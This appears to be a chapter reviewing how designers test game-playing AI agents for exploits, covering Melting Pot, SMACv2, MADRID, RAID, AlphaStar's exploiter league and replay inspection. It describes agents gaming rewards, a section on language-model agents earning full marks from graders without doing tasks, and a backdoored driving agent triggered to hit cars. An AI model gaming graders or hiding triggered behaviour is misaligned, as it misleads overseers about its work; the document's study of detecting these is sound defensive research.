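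Leibo and colleagues explain that agents trained on shared rewards learned only to cooperate, so defectors can exploit them. That fits the results with hare hunters but not those with stag hunters, in the last column. Among stag hunters, hunting stag is the right choice, yet the reward-sharing agent earned less than half as much as the selfish one. The tie rule may partly explain this. A reward-sharing agent has no reason to care which of two stag hunters sits out for 200 steps, so it may never have learned to fire first.

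### Why a raw score needs company

A low score in a new scenario might only mean that the scenario is hard. Comparing it with the exploiters' score helps check this. In Capture the Flag, the groups trained by self-play scored between −12 and −15 against an unfamiliar team of bots, while exploiters scored around −2, so a much better result was possible.

Exploiters can also fail. In King of the Hill, where two teams fight for the middle of the map, an exploiter scored −990 against one team of bots, the same as an agent acting at random. A group trained by self-play with the V-MPO algorithm scored −3. The exploiter had to learn from scratch against a strong team, whereas the self-play agents' opponents improved along with them. In the 2022 release, exploiters did no better than random in 16 scenarios, and in five of those the designers found a stronger agent to replace the exploiter.

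An agent can also score well without being able to do the task. None of the groups learned to cook anything in the suite's kitchen games, where they scored zero in training. But when a random agent joined three bots that were competent cooks in one of these kitchens, it scored 199, compared with 269 for the exploiter and 125 for the V-MPO agent. The bots did the cooking, all the players shared the reward, and the random agent mostly stayed out of the way.

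Scores in a game called Coins were misleading in a different way. The random agent did so badly that every trained agent looked good on the rescaled score. Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and discovered that none of them had learned to cooperate.

The universalisation test, in which copies of a single agent fill every place, can reveal failures that don't show up in tests with unfamiliar bots. In one chemistry-themed game, players have to keep two cycles of reactions going. A group of OPRE agents scored 238 in training and between 139 and 178 in the four scenarios with bots, which looks like a moderate and fairly even loss. In the universalisation test, the score was 1.5, because the agents had divided up the work and copies of one specialist could not do the rest of it.

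*CoDreamer* (2024) trains and evaluates agents on four Melting Pot games but excludes the suite's unfamiliar scenarios, because it studies cooperation between agents that trained together. That choice is legitimate, but readers can't tell from the resulting scores whether the agents rely on habits that work only with their training partners.

### Two contests

Researchers can overfit to public scenarios even if their agents never train on them. The 2023 Melting Pot contest tried to prevent this with hidden scenarios. It used four substrates, 22 public scenarios and 51 hidden ones (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*). For ten days, teams could also see their scores on 12 of the hidden scenarios and adjust their agents. They then chose up to three earlier submissions for the final test on all 51.

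Eight of the 73 teams in the public phase beat the best of DeepMind's baseline agents, as did eight of the 23 teams in the final. So some agents generalised to co-players that neither they nor their designers had encountered.

However, some of the successful entries relied on hard-coded rules. Anyone who studies the public scenarios can write rules for the types of bot that appear in them, and the organisers deliberately drew the hidden scenarios from the same types. People can therefore still tailor an agent to the known types, even though keeping the scenarios secret stops them from tailoring it to a particular bot.

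A successor, the Concordia Contest, did the same for language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five games played in ordinary text. In one, friends try to agree on a pub, which may turn out to be closed. In another, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. All 25 teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so they competed on the code around it, such as memory and planning routines. The organisers scored the agents in 14 hidden scenarios and then had the best entries play one another.

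The average score was 0.426, where 0 and 1 are the theoretical minimum and maximum for each scenario. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline that the organisers call the rational agent. Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Several teams said their agents scored much higher in development than in the final test. Smith and colleagues suggest that this may be overfitting, which is plausible, but the drop could also have come from a change in co-players. All the co-players in development were inclined to cooperate, and some in the final test were not. Nobody trained exploiters on the hidden scenarios, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from overfitting and how much from less cooperative co-players.

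### Winning StarCraft battles blind

By 2022, the best algorithms won nearly all the battles in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which is meant to test coordination. To find out how much of this success required observing the game, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained "open-loop" agents, whose policies received only the current time step and the agent's own identity. Such an agent can't see enemies, teammates or its own health, so it can only learn a script, such as "at step 12, unit 3 moves left".

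In four of the benchmark's 14 battles, the scripted agents did as well as agents that could see and were trained with the same learning algorithm. In several others, they won less often but still did respectably. The researchers failed to train any good script in only four battles.

Scripts work because the original battles always began with the same units in the same places, against an enemy that followed fixed rules. If nothing in a game is random, the starting position and the team's own actions determine everything that happens, so a team that has found one winning sequence can repeat it without observing the battle.

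A second experiment supports this. Ellis and colleagues took agents that could see and tried to predict the values these agents assigned to their situation at each step. The predictions used none of the agents' observations, yet for most of a battle they were off by only 5 to 10 percent of the average value.

The benchmark itself was degenerate, because agents could achieve a high win rate without the skill it was supposed to measure. Agents that could see the game may well have used what they saw instead of memorising a script, but nobody could tell from the win rate. By then, more than 600 papers had cited the benchmark.

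The new version, SMACv2, changes three things:

- It draws each team at random from three unit types before every battle.
- It randomises starting positions. The two armies either mirror each other across the map, or the enemy surrounds the agents.
- It gives each type of unit its own sight and attack range, instead of one range for all.

After these changes, the scripted agents could not learn a good policy on any map. The leading algorithms won about half their battles when the armies were equal and very few when 20 units faced 23.

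Ellis and colleagues trained new agents on the new battles rather than reusing agents trained on the old ones, so the fall in win rates from nearly 100 percent to about half mainly shows that the game got harder. There is better evidence that the new battles require agents to react to what they see: blind agents failed on maps where sighted agents still won often. Training an agent without the information that a skill requires is an easy check for any benchmark, and it needs no new scenarios.

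In an optional harder mode, only the first agent to spot an enemy is guaranteed to see it. But the software also gave each agent a list of its legal actions, which could reveal hidden enemies because attacking an enemy was legal only when it was in range. Hiding enemies made little difference while agents had this list, so the designers removed the list.

SMACv2 also generates battles using the same probabilities in training and testing, so although it prevents agents from memorising one battle, it doesn't test how they cope with a kind of battle they have never met. It also wouldn't have stopped agents from farming shields, because Protoss units have shields wherever they start.

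### Less randomness in hide-and-seek

Randomising the training games can change what agents learn. Hide-and-seek agents went through fewer stages of strategy without walls, but team size also mattered. Among the versions without walls, the only one that varied the number of players per side got furthest. With randomly placed walls, agents reached all six stages even without varied teams or varied boxes.

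Baker and colleagues point out that tool use is hard to discover because only a very specific series of actions leads to a reward. Varied layouts probably help by producing some easy cases, such as a ramp that happens to start beside a fort.

The most varied versions of the game all produced box surfing, the fifth of the six stages, while the least varied ones never got that far. This counts against the idea that variety prevents exploits.

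The trained agents also coped with games outside their training range. The hiders' reward declined only gradually when the researchers added a fourth, fifth or sixth hider, a third or fourth ramp, or extra boxes.

In a more demanding test, Baker and colleagues built five single-agent tasks from the same kinds of objects and trained the hide-and-seek agents further on them. For comparison, they trained one set of agents from scratch and another that had previously learned by seeking out unfamiliar situations.

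| Task | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|
| Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Faster and better than both comparisons |
| Lock four boxes in an order that must be discovered | Faster and better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Faster and better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went left or right behind a wall | Slightly worse than the agents trained to explore |
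| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as training from scratch, but slower |

The last result is surprising because the agents had spent hundreds of millions of games building forts, yet this experience slowed them down when the task was to build a shelter. The researchers attribute this to the agents' skills not being separate from the rest of what they learned, which makes the skills hard to reuse.

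The first premise of the argument fails here, because fort building was what the designers had hoped for and it still didn't carry over to a closely related task. An agent can do poorly in a new setting because it learned a legitimate skill too narrowly, so a poor result is a reason to look more closely at the agent but doesn't prove that it was exploiting anything.

### How to read a cross-play table

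The easiest way to get unfamiliar co-players is to repeat the training from a different random starting point. A cross-play table shows how well agents from each run play with agents from every other run. In this invented example, four runs of one method produced agents for a cooperative game with a maximum score of 20.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average with other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
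| **Run 1** | 20 | 3 | 19 | 12 | 11.3 |
| **Run 2** | 3 | 20 | 4 | 12 | 6.3 |
| **Run 3** | 19 | 4 | 20 | 13 | 12.0 |
| **Run 4** | 12 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 12.3 |

The diagonal holds the scores with familiar partners, which average 18.75. The other cells average 10.5, a gap of 8.25 points.

The individual cells are more informative than the averages. Agents from runs 1 and 3 play together almost perfectly, so they probably learned the same convention, while those from run 2 learned another. Run 4 has the worst score on the diagonal but the best average with agents from other runs, so a designer who picked the agent with the highest training score would have rejected it.

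Run 2 looks bad partly because of which other runs are in the table. If two more runs had happened to adopt its convention, its average would have risen without any change in the agent. A bigger problem is that if all four runs learned the same exploit, every cell would be high and the table would look like a success.

Win rates from a two-player zero-sum game can be put in a table with a row for each agent and a column for each opponent. The diagonal, where each agent plays its own copy, is uninformative because the agent wins half the time if the two take turns at each role. The lowest win rate in each row is the most important number, because it can reveal a weakness that the average hides, such as when an agent beats nine opponents but always loses to the tenth.

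### How many scenarios are enough?

Suppose that a flaw reveals itself in a fraction q of all possible scenarios, and that a designer tests n of them, drawn independently. The chance that none of them reveals it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a flaw shows up in 1 percent of scenarios, the probability that 300 tests all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about one in twenty. The table applies the same formula to the suites described above.

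| Scenarios | Chance of missing a 1% flaw |
|---|---|
| 14 (Concordia's hidden set) | 87% |
| 51 (the Melting Pot contest's hidden set) | 60% |
| 250 (Melting Pot 2.0) | 8% |
| 300 | 5% |

These figures are optimistic because scenarios in a real suite are not independent. Many share a map, a set of rules or a family of bots. If 300 scenarios are really 30 groups of ten near-copies, the chance of a miss is closer to 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent. The formula also assumes that someone notices the flaw whenever it appears. If testers overlook a small drop in score half the time, q is effectively halved, and the chance of missing the flaw in 300 independent tests rises to 22 percent.

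As a rule of thumb, if a flaw appears in a fraction q of games, it takes about 3/q random tests to reduce the risk of missing it to 5 percent. For a one-in-a-million flaw, that means three million games, which the hide-and-seek simulator could play in about 46 minutes. With a fast simulator, deciding what to draw the scenarios from is often harder than running enough tests. Random samples of ordinary Go games, for example, would almost never include the ring-shaped traps that beat KataGo, so it makes sense to search for bad scenarios instead of drawing them at random.

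### When every scenario has the same bug

The strongest objection to scenario testing is that all the scenarios usually run on one simulator. Box surfing works in any arena with a ramp and a loose box, regardless of the layout or who is hiding. For an exploit like this, q is zero, so (1 − q)ⁿ is 1 however many scenarios the designer runs.

Melting Pot, by design, tests agents on the same substrate they trained on. Agapiou and colleagues say that the suite measures generalisation to new social situations and mostly leaves physical ones aside. If hide-and-seek were one of its games, seekers that had learned to surf on boxes would still score highly against unfamiliar hiders by surfing into their forts.

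The test could even favour the exploit. A seeker that doesn't surf has to get into whatever fort it finds, and some forts are harder to enter than others. A surfer needs the same two objects every time, so its scores would probably vary less between scenarios. A designer who takes steady scores as a sign of real skill would then choose the surfer.

Testing agents in a second simulator can help when the bug is in the first one's physics engine, because a different engine may not have the same bug. The vanishing ramps seem to have come from the way MuJoCo handles contact between objects, so a different engine might well have stopped them. Surfing came from the designers' rule that agents can push themselves along without touching the ground. Anyone who moved the game to another engine would probably copy that rule, so agents could still surf. A flawed reward would probably be copied too.

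A safer approach is to have a second team write the game from a description, without seeing the original code. Even then, people tend to make similar mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written independently from one specification. Across a million test inputs, the programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance.

A second simulator also causes false alarms, because friction, timing and the weight of a box will all differ slightly, and this hurts strategies that don't exploit a bug too. Comparing strategies helps. If seekers that climb ramps drop from 80 percent of wins to 65 in the new simulator, and seekers that surf drop from 80 to 5, the much larger drop is good evidence that surfing depended on the bug.

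Ellis and colleagues recommend evaluating algorithms on several benchmarks, because papers in this field most often use only one. Using several protects against a research community tuning its methods to the quirks of a single game. It doesn't reveal whether a particular agent is cheating, since researchers train new agents for each benchmark.

Testing in the real world rules out exploits that rely on unrealistic physics, so agents could not surf on boxes in a physical version of hide-and-seek. Real trials are ultimately the test that matters for robots and aircraft, but they are slow and expensive, and a small number of them can miss a flaw, just as in simulation. A flaw that appears in one trial out of ten has a 12 percent chance of not appearing in 20 trials. Many games also have no physical version to test, including StarCraft, which exists only as software and whose bugs are part of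 the game itself.

Another limit of testing agents in the real world is that it exposes only exploits that rely on errors in the simulated physics. The hiders that protected their food by imprisoning the seekers could do the same with real boxes, so they would pass the test every time.

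## Training agents to search for exploits

Test scenarios cover only what somebody thought of or a random generator happened to produce. Probably nobody would have written a hide-and-seek test about riding on boxes, but agents learned this "box surfing" on their own during training because it increased their reward. Designers can use the same process for testing by rewarding a second agent, or some other search program, for making the first one fail. They need a score that rises when the tester finds a flaw, but they don't have to describe the flaw in advance.

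The idea of training agents to search for exploits is older than the neural-network agents described so far. Blackadar and Denzinger, in *Behavior Learning-Based Testing of Starcraft Competition Entries*, tested programs from a 2010 StarCraft contest by learning sequences of unit commands that provoked unwanted behaviour. Most newer methods either search for starting positions that an agent handles badly or train a new opponent to beat it.

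### Searching for bad football positions

TiZero learned to play simulated eleven-a-side football over 45 days on a large computer cluster and beat earlier learned agents by a wide margin. MADRID, which Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, searches for positions in which TiZero plays badly, without changing TiZero's policy. Each position specifies the coordinates of the ball and 20 players (the goalkeepers stay near their goals). Play stops at the first goal or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 steps in a full match.

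The search scores each position by TiZero's regret. As in PAIRED, another policy, here called the reference policy, stands in for the best possible one:

estimated regret = U(reference, TiZero) − U(TiZero, TiZero)

Here U(A, B) is the average result for team A against team B from that position, counting 1 if A scores, −1 if B scores and 0 if nobody does. Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 reference policies: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training, and the game's easy, medium and hard bots. The search then runs as follows:

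1. The software divides the pitch into 160 cells, makes a separate copy of this grid for each reference policy, and puts random positions into some of the cells.
2. It picks a stored position and moves the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. From the new position, the reference policy plays against TiZero four times, and TiZero plays against itself four times.
4. The software works out the estimated regret and finds the cell where the ball now lies. If that cell is empty or holds a position with lower regret, the new position takes its place.
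5. It returns to step 2, for 5,000 rounds in all.

Keeping the worst case in each grid cell forces the search to cover the whole pitch. Without the grid, the stored positions could all be slight variations on the single worst one. Each stored position is also a starting point for finding a worse one.

Two simpler searches did worse than MADRID. One drew random positions and kept no grid. Its average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero is better than the reference policies in most random positions, so a designer who tested only random positions would have concluded that TiZero was fine. The other search kept the grid but generated every candidate from scratch. It did about as well as MADRID at first, then fell behind.

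A supposedly weaker policy did better than TiZero in around 90 percent of the positions MADRID kept, and the reference policies scored against TiZero about 70 percent of the time. Samvelyan and colleagues watched the worst cases and described 11 kinds of mistake. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gives the other side a free kick, and sometimes shot into its own goal under no pressure. Its players always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so in one case an opponent walked past three defenders with the ball and scored. In other positions, the player with the ball ran back and forth for no reason, or the whole team retreated to defend while the ball was near the opponents' goal.

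Most of these are ordinary mistakes, though TiZero's trouble with slow opponents may have come from training against copies of itself that always sprint. It is unclear how much the mistakes matter in real matches, because MADRID can put players in arrangements that no match would produce, and the experiments don't measure how often TiZero gets into positions like these on its own.

### What regret can miss

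U(reference, TiZero) can't exceed U(best, TiZero), because no policy does better against TiZero than the best possible one. This makes the estimated regret a lower bound on the true regret. A high estimate means TiZero has a real weakness, but TiZero may still have one when the estimate is low, because the reference policy may be too weak to exploit it.

Suppose that the other side never scores from some position, and that the best policy would score 90 percent of the time, TiZero 30 percent and the reference policy 20 percent. The true regret is 0.6, but the estimate is −0.1, so the search would discard the position as soon as it found one with a higher estimate. The results fit this, since later and stronger versions of TiZero exposed larger regrets than early ones when used as the reference.

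The choice of reference policies also limits what the search can find. If TiZero made a mistake throughout its training, the 48 saved versions would make it too, and only the three bots could reveal it. This may have happened with passing. The bots regularly passed to whoever was best placed to score, and comparing TiZero with them showed that it tended not to.

The lower bound holds for true averages, but four plays give only a rough estimate of them. Suppose TiZero and a reference policy each score half the time from some position. On average, once in 256 tries, the reference will score in all four of its plays and TiZero in none, giving an apparent regret of 1. In 5,000 tries that would happen about 20 times, and the search keeps such results. Replaying the stored positions a few dozen times would filter out results caused by chance. Luck probably doesn't explain the offside passes, because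 Samvelyan and colleagues observed them frequently.

### Training forwards to beat a goalkeeper

In Electronic Arts' ice hockey game NHL 26, software controls the goalkeeper. Human testers look for tricks that score too easily, and have to look again whenever the developers change the goalkeeper. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) automated part of this work in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (RAID) by training a forward to score with only the goalkeeper defending.

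They first tried ordinary reinforcement learning, with 20 runs from different random starting points. Nine runs learned a snapshot from the left side of the goal and eleven learned a backhand from the right. Both strategies worked well, so the agents had no incentive to find a third. To find more exploits this way, the developers would have had to change the goalkeeper to stop both shots and then train again.

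RAID instead stops paying for what it has already found:

1. It trains a forward until the forward scores on 90 percent of its attempts or stops improving for 50,000 steps.
2. The trained forward plays until it has scored 100 goals. RAID records their average shooting position and the most common type of shot.
3. It adds this strategy to a list, unless the forward scores on less than 10 percent of its attempts.
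4. It trains a new forward, which earns nothing for a shot within 2 metres of a listed strategy that used the same type of shot.

| | Ordinary training | RAID, first experiment | RAID, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards trained | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Different strategies found | 2 | 19 | 10 |
| Time | 16 to 152 minutes per run | 48 hours | 14 hours |

The first ten forwards in each RAID experiment all produced usable strategies, including the two from ordinary training. In the longer experiment, only three of the last eleven forwards did, so Fuchs and colleagues stopped there.

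Fuchs and colleagues showed their first results to the game's developers, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The experiment used an old version of the game in which those exploits still worked. This is good evidence that RAID finds exploits testers care about. But the researchers don't report how many exploits the testers knew of in total, so we can't tell what share RAID missed. A person also has to decide which of the other strategies are exploits and which are legitimate hockey tactics.

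Testers would have little use for an exploit that no human player could copy, so the researchers limited the forward to human controls. It used the two sticks and five of the buttons on a game controller, with its stick movements smoothed by the software. It could press only one button at a time and acted once every five frames. These limits are not especially strict. At 60 frames a second, the forward could make 60 decisions in five seconds, whereas AlphaStar was capped at 22 actions. The forward also received exact positions and speeds, which a human player has to judge by eye. A tester would therefore still need to try each exploit by hand.

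### Deciding what counts as different

Any search for varied exploits needs a rule for when two exploits count as the same, and that rule determines what the search can find. In RAID's longer experiment, two forwards shot from almost the same place but skated in from opposite sides. RAID found both tricks only because one used a backhand and the other a snapshot. If both had ended in a backhand, the second would have earned no reward. MADRID similarly keeps only the position with the highest regret for each ball cell in each reference policy's grid. If TiZero would shoot into its own goal from one position and pass to an offside player from another, and the ball is in the same cell in both, each grid can keep only one of them.

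The rule can also fail to block repeats. One forward took its shots from either of two places, depending on where it started, and about a third of them fell outside the 2-metre circle around its average shooting position. In the extreme case, a forward that shoots equally often from two spots 5 metres apart has an average position 2.5 metres from each. RAID would then block an area where the forward never shoots and keep rewarding shots from both spots.

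Some forwards scored without shooting. The researchers had not expected this, and their software at first missed these goals because it recorded a strategy only when the forward took a shot. They fixed the bug by using the puck's last position before the goal. Their rule is at least one that a tester can understand. A tester who wants fewer near-duplicates can widen the circle to 4 metres, and can add known exploits to the list before training starts.

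Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-oriented testing for competitive game agent via constraint-guided adversarial agent training*, add constraints to the attacker's training so that it finds more varied exploits. For example, if an attacker always wins StarCraft battles by rushing in early, a limit on early attacks would push it to find another way to win. The method must determine which constraints are suitable, when to add one and which one to choose. On four StarCraft II maps, it exposed more varied failures than the leading alternatives did. Designers normally constrain agents to prevent exploits, but here the constraints apply only to the attacker and help it find new ones. A constraint that is too broad could rule out undiscovered exploits.

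### Exploiters in AlphaStar's league

A tester can also work alongside the agent during training. According to DeepMind (2019), the AlphaStar project included agents "whose sole purpose is to expose weaknesses of the main agent". Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league with twelve learning agents, four for each of the game's three playable races:

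| Agent | Number | Main opponents | What happens after it saves a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Itself and all earlier players | Continues training |
| Main exploiter | 3 | The current main agents | Starts again from imitated human play |
| League exploiter | 6 | All earlier players | Starts again one time in four |

The league saved a copy of a main exploiter once it beat all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or when its time ran out. The exploiter then started again from human play, which encouraged it to find a different weakness. The exploiters didn't have to be good all-round players, and some of their strategies would have been easy for a prepared opponent to beat.

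The main agents then had to practise against these strategies. If a main agent chose opponents at random from hundreds of saved players, it would rarely meet a dangerous specialist. The league therefore gave more games to opponents that the agent found difficult. If x is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, the opponent's weight is

(1 − x)ᵖ

where p controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats 90 percent of the time has a weight of 0.01. The agent therefore plays the first 25 times as often.

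In a smaller test, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 1,540 to 1,824. On the usual Elo scale, a player with that advantage wins about five games out of six.

Over 44 days of training, the main exploiters became less successful, and the main agents did better against opponents kept out of training. Vinyals and colleagues took these results together as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. But exploiters also fail more often if they get worse at searching. Huang, Wu and colleagues rebuilt the league in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* and concluded that its exploiters lost their ability to find weaknesses late in training. They also point out that in AlphaStar's published games, strong players easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player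 builds gun turrets near the enemy's base early in the game.

Huang and colleagues gave each exploiter a strategy to pursue. Some exploiters refined strategies that already worked well for the main agent, and others tried strategies it had barely explored. After five days of training, the researchers played the main agents from five versions of the league against one another and recorded each agent's worst result.

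| Version of the league | Lowest win rate against any of the others |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 6% |
| With exploiters given random strategies | 12% |
| With exploiters given chosen strategies | 21% |
| With opponent prediction only | 19% |
| With chosen strategies and opponent prediction | 50% |

Better-directed exploiters and training agents to predict what the opponent was doing both helped, and combining them produced the largest gain. After ten days, the rebuilt AlphaStar's lowest win rate against any player from either league was 1 percent, compared with 44 percent for the full new method. The rebuilt league ran for far less time and with much less computing power than the original, so these figures don't show how fragile the original AlphaStar was.

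Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their matches against people did not measure how well AlphaStar would do against an opponent who could play it repeatedly. Huang and colleagues tested their own agent in 20 games against each of three professionals, whom they encouraged to look for weaknesses. The agent led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they got to know it, and it finished with two 10–10 draws and one 12–8 win. Huang and colleagues conclude that the players never found a strategy that kept working. That may be right, but the players were still catching up when the games ended, and 20 games gave each of them little time to find one.

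### Probing an environment before training

By 2026, some developers of language models were using a dedicated agent to attack training environments before training any model in them. An environment usually consists of a task, such as repairing a program, and software that grades the result. The attacking agent tries to get full marks without doing the task, and the developers fix each flaw it finds.

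Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, found that 16 percent of 1,968 tasks could be exploited this way. Their method alternates between an attacker and a second model that repairs the grader. A third model then attempts the task honestly, because a careless repair can also reject honest work. The process ends when the attacker fails three times in a row, or after a fixed number of rounds. After the repairs, a stronger attacker failed in all its attempts on one set of tasks, and its success rate on another fell from 39 percent to 17 percent.

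Xiaomi's developers repeated the attacks and repairs until their attacker could not find a successful exploit in any environment, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Audits during training still confirmed some cheating, in fewer than 2 percent of attempts.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained teams of up to nine cooperating agents in 147 environments. They audited the environments beforehand, but write that the real test came during training, when they made 305 fixes. One of their lessons is "The policy is the most thorough auditor." This makes sense, because each audit during training covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. If one attempt in 10,000 finds a flaw, an attacker that stops after three attempts will almost certainly miss it.

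Repairs need testing too. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) show in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* that blocking one recorded exploit can leave another route to the same hidden information, so they replay the old exploit and also let agents make fresh attempts. In NHL 26, a failed replay doesn't prove that the exploit is gone, because a forward trained against the old goalkeeper may fail against a slightly different one simply because the timing has changed. Failing to find the exploit in another RAID run doesn't prove it either, since RAID's two experiments each found strategies that the other missed. Fuchs and colleagues recommend that a person try the old exploit by hand.

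### When the search finds nothing

An exploit that a search finds certainly exists, provided that someone can repeat it. How much a designer learns from an unsuccessful search depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a game has a serious exploit, and the search would find it 60 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the exploit exists is still

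0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

With a search that succeeds 95 percent of the time, it would be about 5 percent.

Designers can estimate a search's success rate by planting flaws in the game. The hide-and-seek team could remove the walls from the arena and see whether a new search finds the endless run. The old version of NHL 26 was an accidental test of this kind. If the human testers had known of ten exploits and the search found six, that would suggest a success rate of 60 percent. The rate for unknown exploits is probably lower, because the known ones are those that people were able to find.

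A search can also stop too soon. RAID stops training a forward after 50,000 steps without improvement, which is reasonable for a single attack on goal. In hide-and-seek, 50,000 steps would be about 208 games, far too few for agents to discover box surfing.

Methods based on regret can also miss exploits, because they search for situations in which an agent does badly, and an agent with a working exploit does well. If MADRID searched for weaknesses in seekers that surf on boxes, it would discard the layouts in which surfing wins. It might keep layouts with no loose boxes, where a seeker that climbs ramps would do better, and these could help the designer notice the exploit.

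Testing the losing side doesn't always help either. No seeker can counter the endless run, so the losing seekers have zero regret, even measured against the best possible policy. The search therefore finds nothing, though anyone who watched a single game would see the problem.

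## Human inspection of behaviour

Watching the games can reveal an exploit that the statistics do not show. The StarCraft team did not learn that its agents were leaving the fighting to the built-in AI until the team looked at the battles.

### What the numbers miss

Reward reveals little in a zero-sum game, because the two sides' rewards cancel out. A rating such as Elo is more informative because it compares an agent with earlier versions of itself or with other agents. Under Elo, a player rated D points above its opponent should win a share of games equal to

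1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player that used to win half its games against some opponent and now wins 75 percent has gained about 191 rating points. Baker and colleagues point out that such ratings can't distinguish a new strategy from better execution of an old one. The calculation uses only who won, so an exploit raises the rating as much as a skill that wins as many games.

In this invented example, two training runs of hide-and-seek produce seekers that win equally often.

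| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| What the seekers learned | To drag a ramp to the fort and climb in | To ride a box to the fort and jump in |
| Wins against the old hiders | 75% | 75% |
| Elo gain | 191 | 191 |
| Both sides' rewards combined | 0 | 0 |
| Distance that objects moved per game | 12 m | 12 m |

Only the first row distinguishes the two runs, and someone has to watch the games to fill it in. Counting boxes and ramps separately would help a little, but distance alone doesn't show whether a seeker was bringing a ramp to the fort or a hider was taking it away.

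Scores on separate skill tests didn't match the changes in strategy either. Baker and colleagues saved policies from each of the six stages and tried them on the five single-agent tasks described earlier. The agents' memory improved over training, but their scores on the object-moving tasks were unrelated to the stage they had reached, even though most of the stages consist of moving objects.

### From statistics to replays

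The movement and locking counts that Baker and colleagues logged are more useful for deciding when to inspect the agents' behaviour. When the hiders started building forts, they moved and locked more boxes during preparation. When the seekers took up ramps, ramp movement rose in the main phase. The number of boxes locked during preparation rose again when the hiders learned to defend against surfing.

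A designer can make a routine of this:

1. Save a copy of the policies at regular intervals.
2. Play 900 games with each copy and average every statistic.
3. Find the intervals in which a statistic changed by more than chance would explain.
4. Watch games from just before and just after each change.

Suppose the hiders lock an average of 3 boxes per game, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Over 900 games, the standard error is 0.05 for that average and about 0.07 for the difference between two such averages. A rise to 3.3 boxes is more than four standard errors, so it is almost certainly real, but nobody would notice it by watching ten games. The hide-and-seek simulator could play the 900 games in under a second.

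Someone who spends 30 seconds on each replay can watch 960 games in an eight-hour day, fewer than the simulator played every second. Baker and colleagues, whose own game had only six stages of strategy to recognise, warn that judging progress by watching will become intractable as environments grow and agents keep inventing strategies.

Software can choose the clips. A well-known method called HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, looks for moments when the agent's choice matters most:

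importance(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of its return after taking action a in state s, and the maximum and minimum are taken over all its actions. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds a rule for keeping the clips varied. When a new candidate arrives and the collection is full, the software drops whichever clip leaves the remaining ones most different from one another. Each clip shows equal stretches before and after the chosen moment. Even so, viewers sometimes couldn't tell which part of the behaviour a clip was meant to show, which is a serious problem where the action changes quickly.

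A search for decisive moments could also miss the endless run. A hider that is 50 metres away behind a wall will stay hidden whatever it does in the next step, so its best and worst actions have almost the same value. It makes sense to supplement the clips the search selects with some drawn at random and some from the highest-scoring games. Twenty random clips alone would have a 36 percent chance of missing an exploit that appears in 5 percent of games.

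People can also search the recordings. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested this with a simulated driving agent that behaved normally until a trigger, such as being in a particular lane above another car. It then switched to a second policy, which in some tasks tried to hit other cars. Eight graduate students looked for the trigger with a query tool and five with highlight clips, which is too few people to measure how much the tool helps. The set-up is a good model of a rare exploit, except that the students knew there was a trigger to find.

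People can read written summaries faster than they can watch clips. *From Actions to Words* (2025) asked people to match summaries to three agents, one that pursued its goal, one that was short-sighted and one that acted at random. Recognising an exploit is probably harder than this matching task, because an agent that surfs on boxes pursues its goal as steadily as one that climbs ramps.

### Asking expert players

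Experts know what normal play looks like, which is why Electronic Arts has people search its hockey game for tricks that score too easily. Experts quickly notice unusual play, but it may still be within the rules.

Marc Lanctot of DeepMind told Dharna and colleagues how the company's London office reacted to AlphaGo's 37th move. Lucas Baker, a colleague explaining the match to the room, paused and then tried to work out why the program had chosen the move. For the next hour or two, the group was unsure how the game would go, and if asked, they might well have said that AlphaGo had made a mistake.

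In Diplomacy, Germany normally relies on armies. When Diplodocus played Germany, its early builds were mostly fleets, which are little use for defence, and it left its western border open to France. Markus Zijlstra, the expert who worked on Meta's Diplomacy agents, recalls that most players playing France didn't attack, because they thought a Germany made of fleets was no threat. The opening was extremely effective. Zijlstra suspects that experienced players would improve their average results by adopting it, but still won't play it in full because it feels too risky. A panel of experienced players would probably have reported the opening as a fault.

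Experts can also fail to find a weakness when they have both the records and a strong reason to look. During the Libratus match, the researchers gave the professionals a log every evening of all the hands the program had held, far more than poker players normally see, but the professionals still lost. This may be more because Libratus had few weaknesses than because the players were poor at finding them.

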